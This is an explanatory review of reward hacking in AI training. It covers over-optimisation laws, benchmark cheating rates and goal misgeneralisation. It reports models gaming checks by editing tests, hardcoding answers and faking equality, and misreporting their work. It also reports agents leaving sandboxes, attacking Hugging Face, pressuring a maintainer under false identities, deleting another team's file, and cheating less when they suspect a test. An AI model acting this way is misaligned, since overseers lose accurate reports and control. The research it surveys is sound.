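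OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The user trials, which were meant to catch such faults, relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and these were also a likely cause of the sycophancy. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

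Different rewards can fit the same human judgements, even when those judgements are honest and careful. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices, and Rafailov and colleagues showed that it doesn't change the best policy either. The ambiguity is more serious when it comes from the limited range of responses that people compare. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward for length fits the data as well as a reward for quality. The two rewards rank answers differently only when the policy starts to write answers longer than any that people compared, which Gao and colleagues had seen policies do in other experiments.

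Christiano and colleagues found a similar fault in the game Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model was trained only on comparisons of early play and captured only part of the true reward. Some programs learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they kept up the same rally indefinitely. Collecting comparisons throughout training lets people see such rallies and rate them lower.

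### The over-optimisation laws

These cases are examples of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured the effect. Using people would have required a huge number of judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained much smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of the pairs, optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against them, and tracked how the gold score changed.

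They applied pressure through ordinary reinforcement learning and through best-of-n sampling, in which the language model generates $n$ responses and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. Best-of-n sampling changes the distribution of responses without changing the model's parameters.

Its KL divergence from the original has an exact formula. Rank all possible responses by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The original model draws every rank $u$ equally often, while best-of-n draws it with density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the responses best-of-n picks:

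$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\big[\log n + (n-1)\log u\big]\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Best-of-16 therefore moves about 1.8 nats (2.77 − 0.94), and best-of-1000 moves about 5.9 (6.91 − 1.00). Each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples.

Gao and colleagues found a formula for each method that gives the gold score gained at distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n it is $R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$, and for reinforcement learning it is $R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, with different values of the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The $\alpha$ term describes the early gains and the $\beta$ term the damage that eventually outweighs them.

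The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which reaches zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. For reinforcement learning it is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which reaches zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Substituting these distances into the laws gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score gained | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$ |
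| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $\alpha/\beta$, twice the peak distance | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times the peak distance |

If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, to use invented values, the gain from best-of-n would peak at $d = 2$, which is 4 nats or about 150 samples. The gain would fall to zero at $d = 4$, but that is 16 nats and would take about 24 million samples. The number of samples needed thus limits the damage best-of-n can do, whereas reinforcement learning can run for longer.

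Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and its predictions then held for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning law has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, and they didn't expect it to hold there.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could move further from its starting point before the gold score fell. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar improvement, so KL divergence can't be used to compare how much the two methods have optimised. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and didn't raise the score the policy reached at a given KL divergence. The team warned that this result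 might depend on their training settings.

DPO shows the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true measure of quality and found that the scaling law for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods with no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

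The gold score is also imperfect. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer one proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge". Its top answer out of 100 was about a tornado, and the gold model scored it well below the sponge. But its top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

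### Errors that a KL penalty does not contain

Random error in the reward model can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then has a true reward that is, on average, 1 point above average. Half of the apparent improvement is noise, but responses with higher proxy scores are still better on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model had trained on.

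Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed how much depends on the shape of the noise. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so that one response in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy could copy the starting model 99 percent of the time and give one of these extreme responses the other 1 percent of the time. This adds at least 10 to its average proxy reward. The KL divergence is roughly

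$$0.01 \times \log\frac{0.01}{0.000001} \approx 0.09 \text{ nats}$$

If the policy uses errors above 10,000 instead, it has to do so only 0.1 percent of the time, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.01 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that a policy can gain any amount of proxy reward in this way while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Such a policy is hardly more useful than the starting model, because it almost always behaves as that model does.

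With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, an error above 1,000 is so rare that the same trick would require about 5,000 nats. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough can raise the best policy's true quality to any level. Kwa and colleagues found a similar division when they dropped the penalty and kept only responses whose proxy score exceeded a threshold.

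They then tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences to which the larger model gave unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1 percent of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward while moving more than 13 nats. So the catastrophe they proved possible was unlikely for those models. The proof also doesn't show that ordinary training would find a catastrophic policy. But the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality, so the reassuring half of the theory doesn't strictly apply to them. A reward with an upper limit rules out this particular failure.

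### Abrupt failures in more capable agents

Gao's curves bend smoothly, which would give developers some warning. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases with much less warning. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID-19, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained policy networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

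In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. In one of these, which involved a car joining a motorway, the true reward was for a short average journey time and the proxy was for a high average speed. Small networks merged the car into the traffic, which slowed the other vehicles slightly. Larger ones stopped it on the slip road. The average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway kept their speed, but the stopped car made no progress.

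Making the network larger didn't always do harm. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored higher on both rewards. In the COVID simulation, by contrast, the proxy left out the political consequences of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals began to fill, which kept both illness and economic damage low but would have been hard to justify to the public.

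Testing whether a proxy agrees with the true reward would have missed most of these faults, because the two were usually positively correlated across a given policy's behaviour, even where optimising the proxy did harm. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

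Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. Two sizes are too few to reveal a threshold, so this doesn't contradict Pan's result. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the laws might not hold for models that could.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

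Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how often optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it, and whether developers could stop before the fall. They generated small environments, such as grids and random networks of states, and paired true rewards with proxies that resembled them to varying degrees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it doesn't estimate the risk in any real system.

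Their explanation uses the earlier picture of a reward as a hillside plotted against visit counts. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Training starts inside and moves straight up the proxy's slope. If the uphill directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it. The new direction may lower the true reward, and so may the direction after each later turn.

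A developer who knows that the two slopes differ by at most some angle $\theta$ can stop optimising once the gain in proxy reward per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$ times its steepest possible rate. For an angle of 30 degrees, the threshold is half the maximum rate. If optimisation continued past that point, at least one true reward consistent with that bound would fall.

The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it has to guard against every true reward within the angle, and most of those would have kept rising. The guarantee also does not hold if the true angle is larger than the developer believes.

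### More data, several reward models and model judges

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for how the amount of human judgement affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the achievable improvement in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

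This is because the quality of responses in their model follows a normal distribution, so the best of $N$ responses is at most about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above average. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, so no method of learning from them can do better than picking the best of $2M$. The KL budget $K$ similarly limits the improvement to $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations.

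They tested the part of the law that concerns data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, the formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Returns diminish sharply under either formula. For example, 500 times as much data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 percent. The law also suggests that doubling the comparisons justifies about 0.7 nats more movement, and that going further risks over-optimisation. In these experiments they chose among responses that a fixed model had already written, so the law still needs testing with human raters and with full reinforcement learning.

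When developers collect comparisons may matter as much as how many they collect. If they train in $k$ rounds and fit a new reward model to fresh judgements each time, each round covers a distance of only $d/k$. Adding up Gao and colleagues' law over the rounds gives

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

The last term is the benefit of fresh feedback, which is consistent with what happened in Pong. The calculation assumes the constants stay the same every round and that distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption over several rounds.

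Developers can also train several reward models and lower the scores of responses on which the models disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such ensembles, and other cautious ways of scoring, reduced over-optimisation. One of these, by Eisenstein and colleagues in 2023, found that ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes. If the raters liked flattery, every member will have learned to reward it, so the members won't disagree about flattering responses and the scores won't be lowered.

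Another option is to replace most of the human raters with a language model, often one that marks responses against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that this shifts the gap between the score and what people want without closing it. Such a judge is cheap enough to use on a very large scale, but the model in training is then trained towards another model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots and stylistic preferences. The paper lists rubric graders among those that models can exploit. People can inspect and correct a rubric because its criteria are written down, but it can omit things just as a hand-written reward can.

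On one view, a grader inevitably compresses many qualities into a single score, so very different responses can receive the same mark. A weak judge might rate a valid proof and a fabricated one equally. If fabricating a proof is easier than finding one, training will favour fabrication.

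## How often current language models game their tasks

Automatic checks seem to avoid the weaknesses of human and model judges. The most familiar kind is the unit test, a short program that runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. Nobody has to put a preference into words, and a confident tone doesn't improve the result. A test also costs little to run and gives the same result every time. Developers therefore came to rely on such checks to train reasoning models, and they also use them to measure what finished models can do.

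*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. Suppose three tests check a function that identifies prime numbers, using the inputs 2, 7 and 9. A program that returns "prime" for 2 and 7 and "not prime" for everything else passes all three tests but gets every other prime wrong.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found that models got past tests in four ways. The simplest was to edit the tests, which is the only one of the four that breaks an instruction to leave them alone. Some models wrote code that recognised a test's input and returned the expected answer, as in the prime number example. Others wrote functions that counted how often a test had called them and changed their answer accordingly, or functions that returned an object designed to equal anything it was compared with.

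### Tests that only a cheat can pass

On an ordinary benchmark, a cheat and a genuine solution get the same score, so researchers have to read the code or ask another model to judge it. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by making programming tasks from two existing benchmarks impossible. They changed the tests to contradict the written descriptions.

In one task, the model must write a function that counts the numbers in a range that have as many even digits as odd ones and are divisible by a given number. Between 10 and 20, with 3 as the divisor, the right answer is 2 (12 and 18). The altered test requires 3, so a function can pass only by violating the specification. In a second version, the researchers kept the original test and added a contradictory copy, so no function could pass both without cheating. They told the models to follow the description and not to modify the tests, and allowed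 up to ten submissions.

The impossible tasks based on SWE-bench involve fixing bugs in large software projects. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of them when one expected answer was wrong and 54 percent when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench with one wrong expected answer, it passed 2.9 percent. Because the cheating rate varies so much between tasks, no single figure describes the model's general tendency to cheat.

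These rates count only cheating that worked. A weak model might score low because it tried to cheat and failed, which may partly explain why more capable models generally had higher rates. Anthropic's models were an exception, since Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored their performance and stopped them from editing tests, but not from cheating in the other three ways. Read-only access helped most with Claude models, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on the solvable tasks from 80 to 83 percent, but also raised cheating on the contradictory ones from 33 to 38 percent.

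### Telling a model not to cheat

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that leading models were gaming its tests. In one case that Zhong and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 fooled the scoring program by altering the function that reads the clock. METR also tried adding various requests to the prompt, and Rogero reproduces the results. Asking the model not to cheat made no difference, and it cheated more when asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. All the published rates are multiples of 5 percent, so they could come from as few as 20 runs each, and the smaller differences may be chance.

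Kouremetis (2026) found much larger effects in *Every Model Cheats*, which tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

| Source | Model and task | Change to the instructions | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, in Rogero | METR task | "Please do not cheat" | 80% | 80% |
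| METR, in Rogero | METR task | Use only methods the designer likely intended | 80% | 95% |
| METR, in Rogero | METR task | "Please do not reward hack" | 80% | 70% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, short problems | Stop and explain any flawed test | 92% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues | o3, short problems | Stop and explain any flawed test | Over 85% | 33% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, large projects | Similar strict wording | 66% | 54% |
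| Zhong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1, large projects | Similar strict wording | 55% | 50% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, large projects | Option to flag the task for a person and end the run | 54% | 9% |
| Zhong and colleagues | o3, large projects | Option to flag the task for a person and end the run | 49% | 12% |
| Kouremetis | 22 models, cyber tasks | Forbidden behaviours and a penalty | 33.0% | 8.5% |

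Cheating fell most when the instructions gave the model an acceptable way to finish without passing the test. A model told only not to cheat still has a test it can't pass honestly and no alternative. But the option to flag a task reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1, so this explanation doesn't cover every model.

Forbidding specific behaviours can also lead models to cheat in other ways. Under Kouremetis's stricter prompts, models searched the web for solutions less and probed the testing system more. Four models cheated more often after a warning, but each model had only 23 runs per prompt, so a few runs could produce such a reversal. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable exploits in command-line tasks, partly to test whether a prompt can prevent exploits its writer did not anticipate.

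### Gaming outside programming

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who also ran the test with the empty article file described earlier, tested models for gaming in eight settings, five of which involved no programming. In one, a model records sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale, such as one that belongs to a colleague. In another, a customer service model has to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for rude customers than for friendly ones, so that accidental omissions would not count as gaming.

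Every leading model tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4, from xAI, did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models, in which the second model was the first after further reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model gamed its tasks more in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the programming settings and 43 percent in the others, which fits the training's heavy use of code. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes got too little done in the harder settings to be able to cheat. Giving models more room to reason before answering had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference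 was within the margin of error.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models in small grid worlds that researchers designed in 2017 to study safety. In each world, the model receives an observed reward, while a hidden score measures how well it does what the designers wanted. In one, a dangerous shortcut leads to the goal, and a supervisor is present only some of the time. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28 points of observed reward and 13 on the hidden score.

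Another world is a simplified boat race in which arrow tiles around a circuit give reward. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one tile and back off it, even after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. This loop earned it an average observed reward of 9, while a version of Qwen3 that completed laps earned 24. So although the behavior resembles that of the CoastRunners boat, GPT-5-mini seems to have been stuck in a habit rather than exploiting a flaw.

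The prompts also did not state the purpose of each world. When the researchers told another version of Qwen3 to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, so the original failure was partly due to not knowing the task. A good score can also be misleading; for instance, one Qwen3 model scored very well in a world that tests whether a program resists being switched off, because it mistook the off switch for an object to collect and walked into it.

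Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. The observed reward rose but the hidden score did not, because the models settled early in training on strategies that earned a reasonably high observed reward and never discovered the safe ones.

### Cheating in cybersecurity tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of models' hacking ability. A model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system, and the rules limit what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any attempt to reach the flag by going outside those limits as cheating, without assuming that the model intended to deceive. Another language model reviewed the full record of each run and could miss cases, so AISI treats its figures as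 lower bounds.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for the five models, each from 475 runs: 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, chance alone could move each figure by 2 or 3 points. The difference between the highest and lowest rates is therefore probably real, but the order of the models in between is uncertain.

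AISI had accidentally made one task impossible. The model working on it was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system. The attempt set off a security alert, but it failed and did no damage.

Asking a model whether it cheated was an unreliable way to find out. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often called it allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, by contrast, found an explicit rationale in 72 percent of its cases, according to Rogero. How much a monitor can learn from the reasoning therefore seems to vary between models and tasks.

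Cheating also distorts the measurements that governments and companies use to judge what models can do. With no instruction against cheating, the models Kouremetis tested passed 41.5 percent of tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent legitimately. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that loopholes make comparisons unfair because they penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions.

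In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents, models that act over many steps with little supervision, on a cybersecurity benchmark in an environment that was supposed to keep them offline. The agents got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently in search of a way to cheat on the benchmark. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

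Rogero adds that OpenAI's models had been exploiting one of the company's internal systems for over two months before a crash in early July exposed them. OpenAI fixed the flaws the models had used and continued training. Rogero argues that training during those months reinforced the behaviour.

AISI had its own incident later that month, when agents in 10 of 122 runs took actions on the open internet that were outside the scope of the test. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which in one run used false identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, conditions that ordinary users do not get.

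Two researchers whom Stokel-Walker interviewed drew different lessons. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute saw an old problem of unexpected shortcuts, made worse by people who built agents to hack and then put them in environments with few restrictions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, was more concerned that agents from several companies kept choosing unauthorised routes, even though their developers have billions of dollars at stake in preventing it. Mitchell's account explains why the agents were hacking, but it explains less well why some exceeded their instructions when they could have completed the task as intended.

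### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, where one agent can see what worked for another. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments in which agents wrote code for problems with one faulty test. They could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code just to pass the faulty test. Seven percent of agents working alone broke the rules.

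Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file that listed the code each teammate had submitted and whether it had been accepted. The file was empty in the first round, so agents had nobody to copy, but 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents got the same sentence and an empty file, 30 of 68 cheated. Describing how the grader works was enough to produce most of the cheating that might have looked like a group effect.

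Examples from teammates did have a separate effect. The study's main result, according to Newsroom America, was that 94 percent of agents broke the rules after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only legitimate work. Nearly all the rates in earlier tests come from agents working alone, and a model that cheats in 7 percent of solo runs could cheat far more often in a team once one member has cheated successfully.

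### Whether the problem is receding

The lowest rates for current models come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios that cover ordinary work as well as tests. Faisal reports that in one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

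OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 percent, and Grok 4.7 scored 50.9 percent. The rate seems to be falling across successive models from the same developer, since the earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1 percent and Google's newer Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0 and 19.5 percent.

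Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times, so the low scores are imprecise. A model that cheated once in five runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would average 0.8 percent. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the scenarios secret, so it is harder for developers to train models on them.

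OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic office tasks. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions this because the two models came out less than two months apart and probably had similar training. That argument is partly speculative, and the low rate Gray Swan found for GPT-6.2 Astra is some evidence against it.

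Other tests had given much worse results only months earlier. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any other public model METR had run on the same system. The cheating was so frequent that METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities.

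A model's capability also doesn't consistently predict how often it games its tasks. AISI found no clear trend and suggests that the details of training matter more. Among the studies Rogero compares, one by the software company Cursor found that more capable models cheated more, except in OpenAI's GPT series, while SpecBench found that more capable models cheated less.

A model's rate could also be low partly because it cheats less when it suspects a test, and the rate would then underestimate how often it cheats in ordinary use. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models sometimes remark that they are in an evaluation.

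Recognizing a task can also help a model cheat. Snorkel AI's *Adapting Senior SWE-Bench for more benchmark-aware models* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 noticed that its task resembled a change to a real software project, then considered looking up the published solution. Fewer than 1 percent of runs in the benchmark's first results had shown signs of reward hacking, but Snorkel AI tightened the test because of Fable 5's greater awareness of benchmarks.

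Artificial tests may also exaggerate the danger. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed how well 19 studies measured what they claimed to measure and how far their results would carry over to real use. They judged the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence and not an estimate of probability. The evidence came from two studies that agreed with each other but found low base rates, and neither confirmed that the behaviour arises under natural conditions. The reviewers rated none of the 19 studies highly on whether its results would apply outside the laboratory.

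The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it leaves out most of the measurements above and the attack on Hugging Face. That attack shows that gaming a test can have effects outside it, though it happened during a test. Evidence from everyday work is more limited. According to Rogero, the research group Transluce examined records of real programming sessions and found that models overstated their success or weakened checks on their work at high rates, and that nearly 2 percent of the records contained severe cases.

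Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects complaints that users have posted online. A language model classified 3,607 of them, labelling 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about sessions where nothing went wrong, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often models game their tasks.

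## What a model learns from being rewarded

Even a reward with no loopholes would not determine what a model pursues, because different aims can produce the same behaviour. While those aims earn the same reward, training cannot distinguish between them.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a platform game called CoinRun. The program starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, so the reward matches the intended objective exactly. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the program generally ignored it and ran on to the end, still dodging enemies competently.

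A program that has only learned to run to the right will often bump into the coin, so its score can hide the fact that it isn't pursuing the coin. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained in the same way got the coin in 59 percent of test levels, against 55.5 percent for a baseline program. The paper suggests that the small difference came from skill at avoiding monsters and lava, not from pursuing coins.

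### Why training leaves the goal open

The earlier example of the program that followed a bot in the wrong order was also goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues define it formally by treating the goal as something to infer from behaviour. If $\tau$ is a record of what the program did and $R$ is a possible reward, then

$$P(R \mid \tau) \;\propto\; P(\tau \mid R)\,P(R)$$

A common choice is to make $P(\tau \mid R)$ proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, so that a program pursuing a reward is more likely to produce runs that earn more of it. On the training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" give every run the same score, so no number of training runs can change the odds between them. Suppose each aim is worth 1 and they are equally easy to achieve on the test levels. Each test run that skips the coin and reaches the end then multiplies the odds in favour of "reach the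 right-hand end" by $e$, or about 2.7, and ten such runs multiply them by about 22,000.

Under this definition, the program must earn little of the true reward in the new setting, and its behaviour must look more like the pursuit of some reward than like an unoptimised routine.

Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour a substitute goal when it is simpler to learn than the intended one, or when it gives more frequent feedback. In another experiment, they trained a program to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The target in training had always been both yellow and a line, so the reward did not distinguish colour from shape. In a third experiment, the program earned reward for opening chests with keys, and keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening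 the remaining chests, although spare keys were worthless.

The problem can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Every expression had two unknowns, so each example included questions to the user about their values. When the researchers then gave Gopher 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still generated the question "What's 6?"

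More varied training often helps. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the CoinRun training levels made the program much better at pursuing it. But designers have to guess which features to separate, and they can't separate them all. In particular, if the reward correctly measures its target, no training situation can distinguish a model that aims at that target from one that aims at high reward.

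### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward-trained systems will not, in general, come to aim at reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can do only one. The argument starts from the policy-gradient update, in which the reward only strengthens or weakens whatever produced the action. The update does not require the policy to represent the reward, let alone aim at it.

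Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations active at that moment, which concern rubbish and bins. The robot may later work out what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to do so again, but until then training has never reinforced acting in order to get the button pressed. A robot that had come to care about tidying would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it could train the robot to stop tidying.

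Turner rejects the objection that selecting for high reward should produce systems that seek it, since evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who mainly seek to maximise it. Selection also favours systems that seek anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward exactly when rubbish reaches the bin, a robot that aims to get rubbish into the bin does as well as one that aims for reward. Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the system tries everything, which would quickly destroy a real robot.

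Turner's earlier essay was about systems that learn about reward late, if at all, and he said that it had not yet analysed pretrained language models. Pretraining exposes these models to text about graders, tests and rewards, so reward training can reinforce reasoning about the grader from the start. In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner accepts this point and considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. But he maintains that a model which writes the expected answers into its code has only found an unintended solution, which is different from valuing the reward signal itself. One commenter agreed that the evidence is against pure reward optimisers, but thought that reinforcement learning might still make capable models at least partly seek whatever training selects for.

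Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) develop that idea in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* by asking how far each possible motive leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen the motive. In their example, a coding model's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, and some of the tests are wrong. A model that wants to write correct code loses reward on every faulty test. A model avoids this loss if it wants reward itself, if it has a hidden long-term aim and sees that it must score well now to have influence later, or if it has a mix of narrow motives, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing the reward model in another.

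These motives can all produce the same scores, so predicting which one a model will learn depends on other considerations. A general motive has an advantage whenever training introduces an unfamiliar environment, because the model can work out what is rewarded there without having a specialised habit. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward function, a few narrow motives may be enough. Mallen and Shlegeris also don't expect real models to be perfectly adapted to their rewards. Many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the hacks that would have been rewarded.

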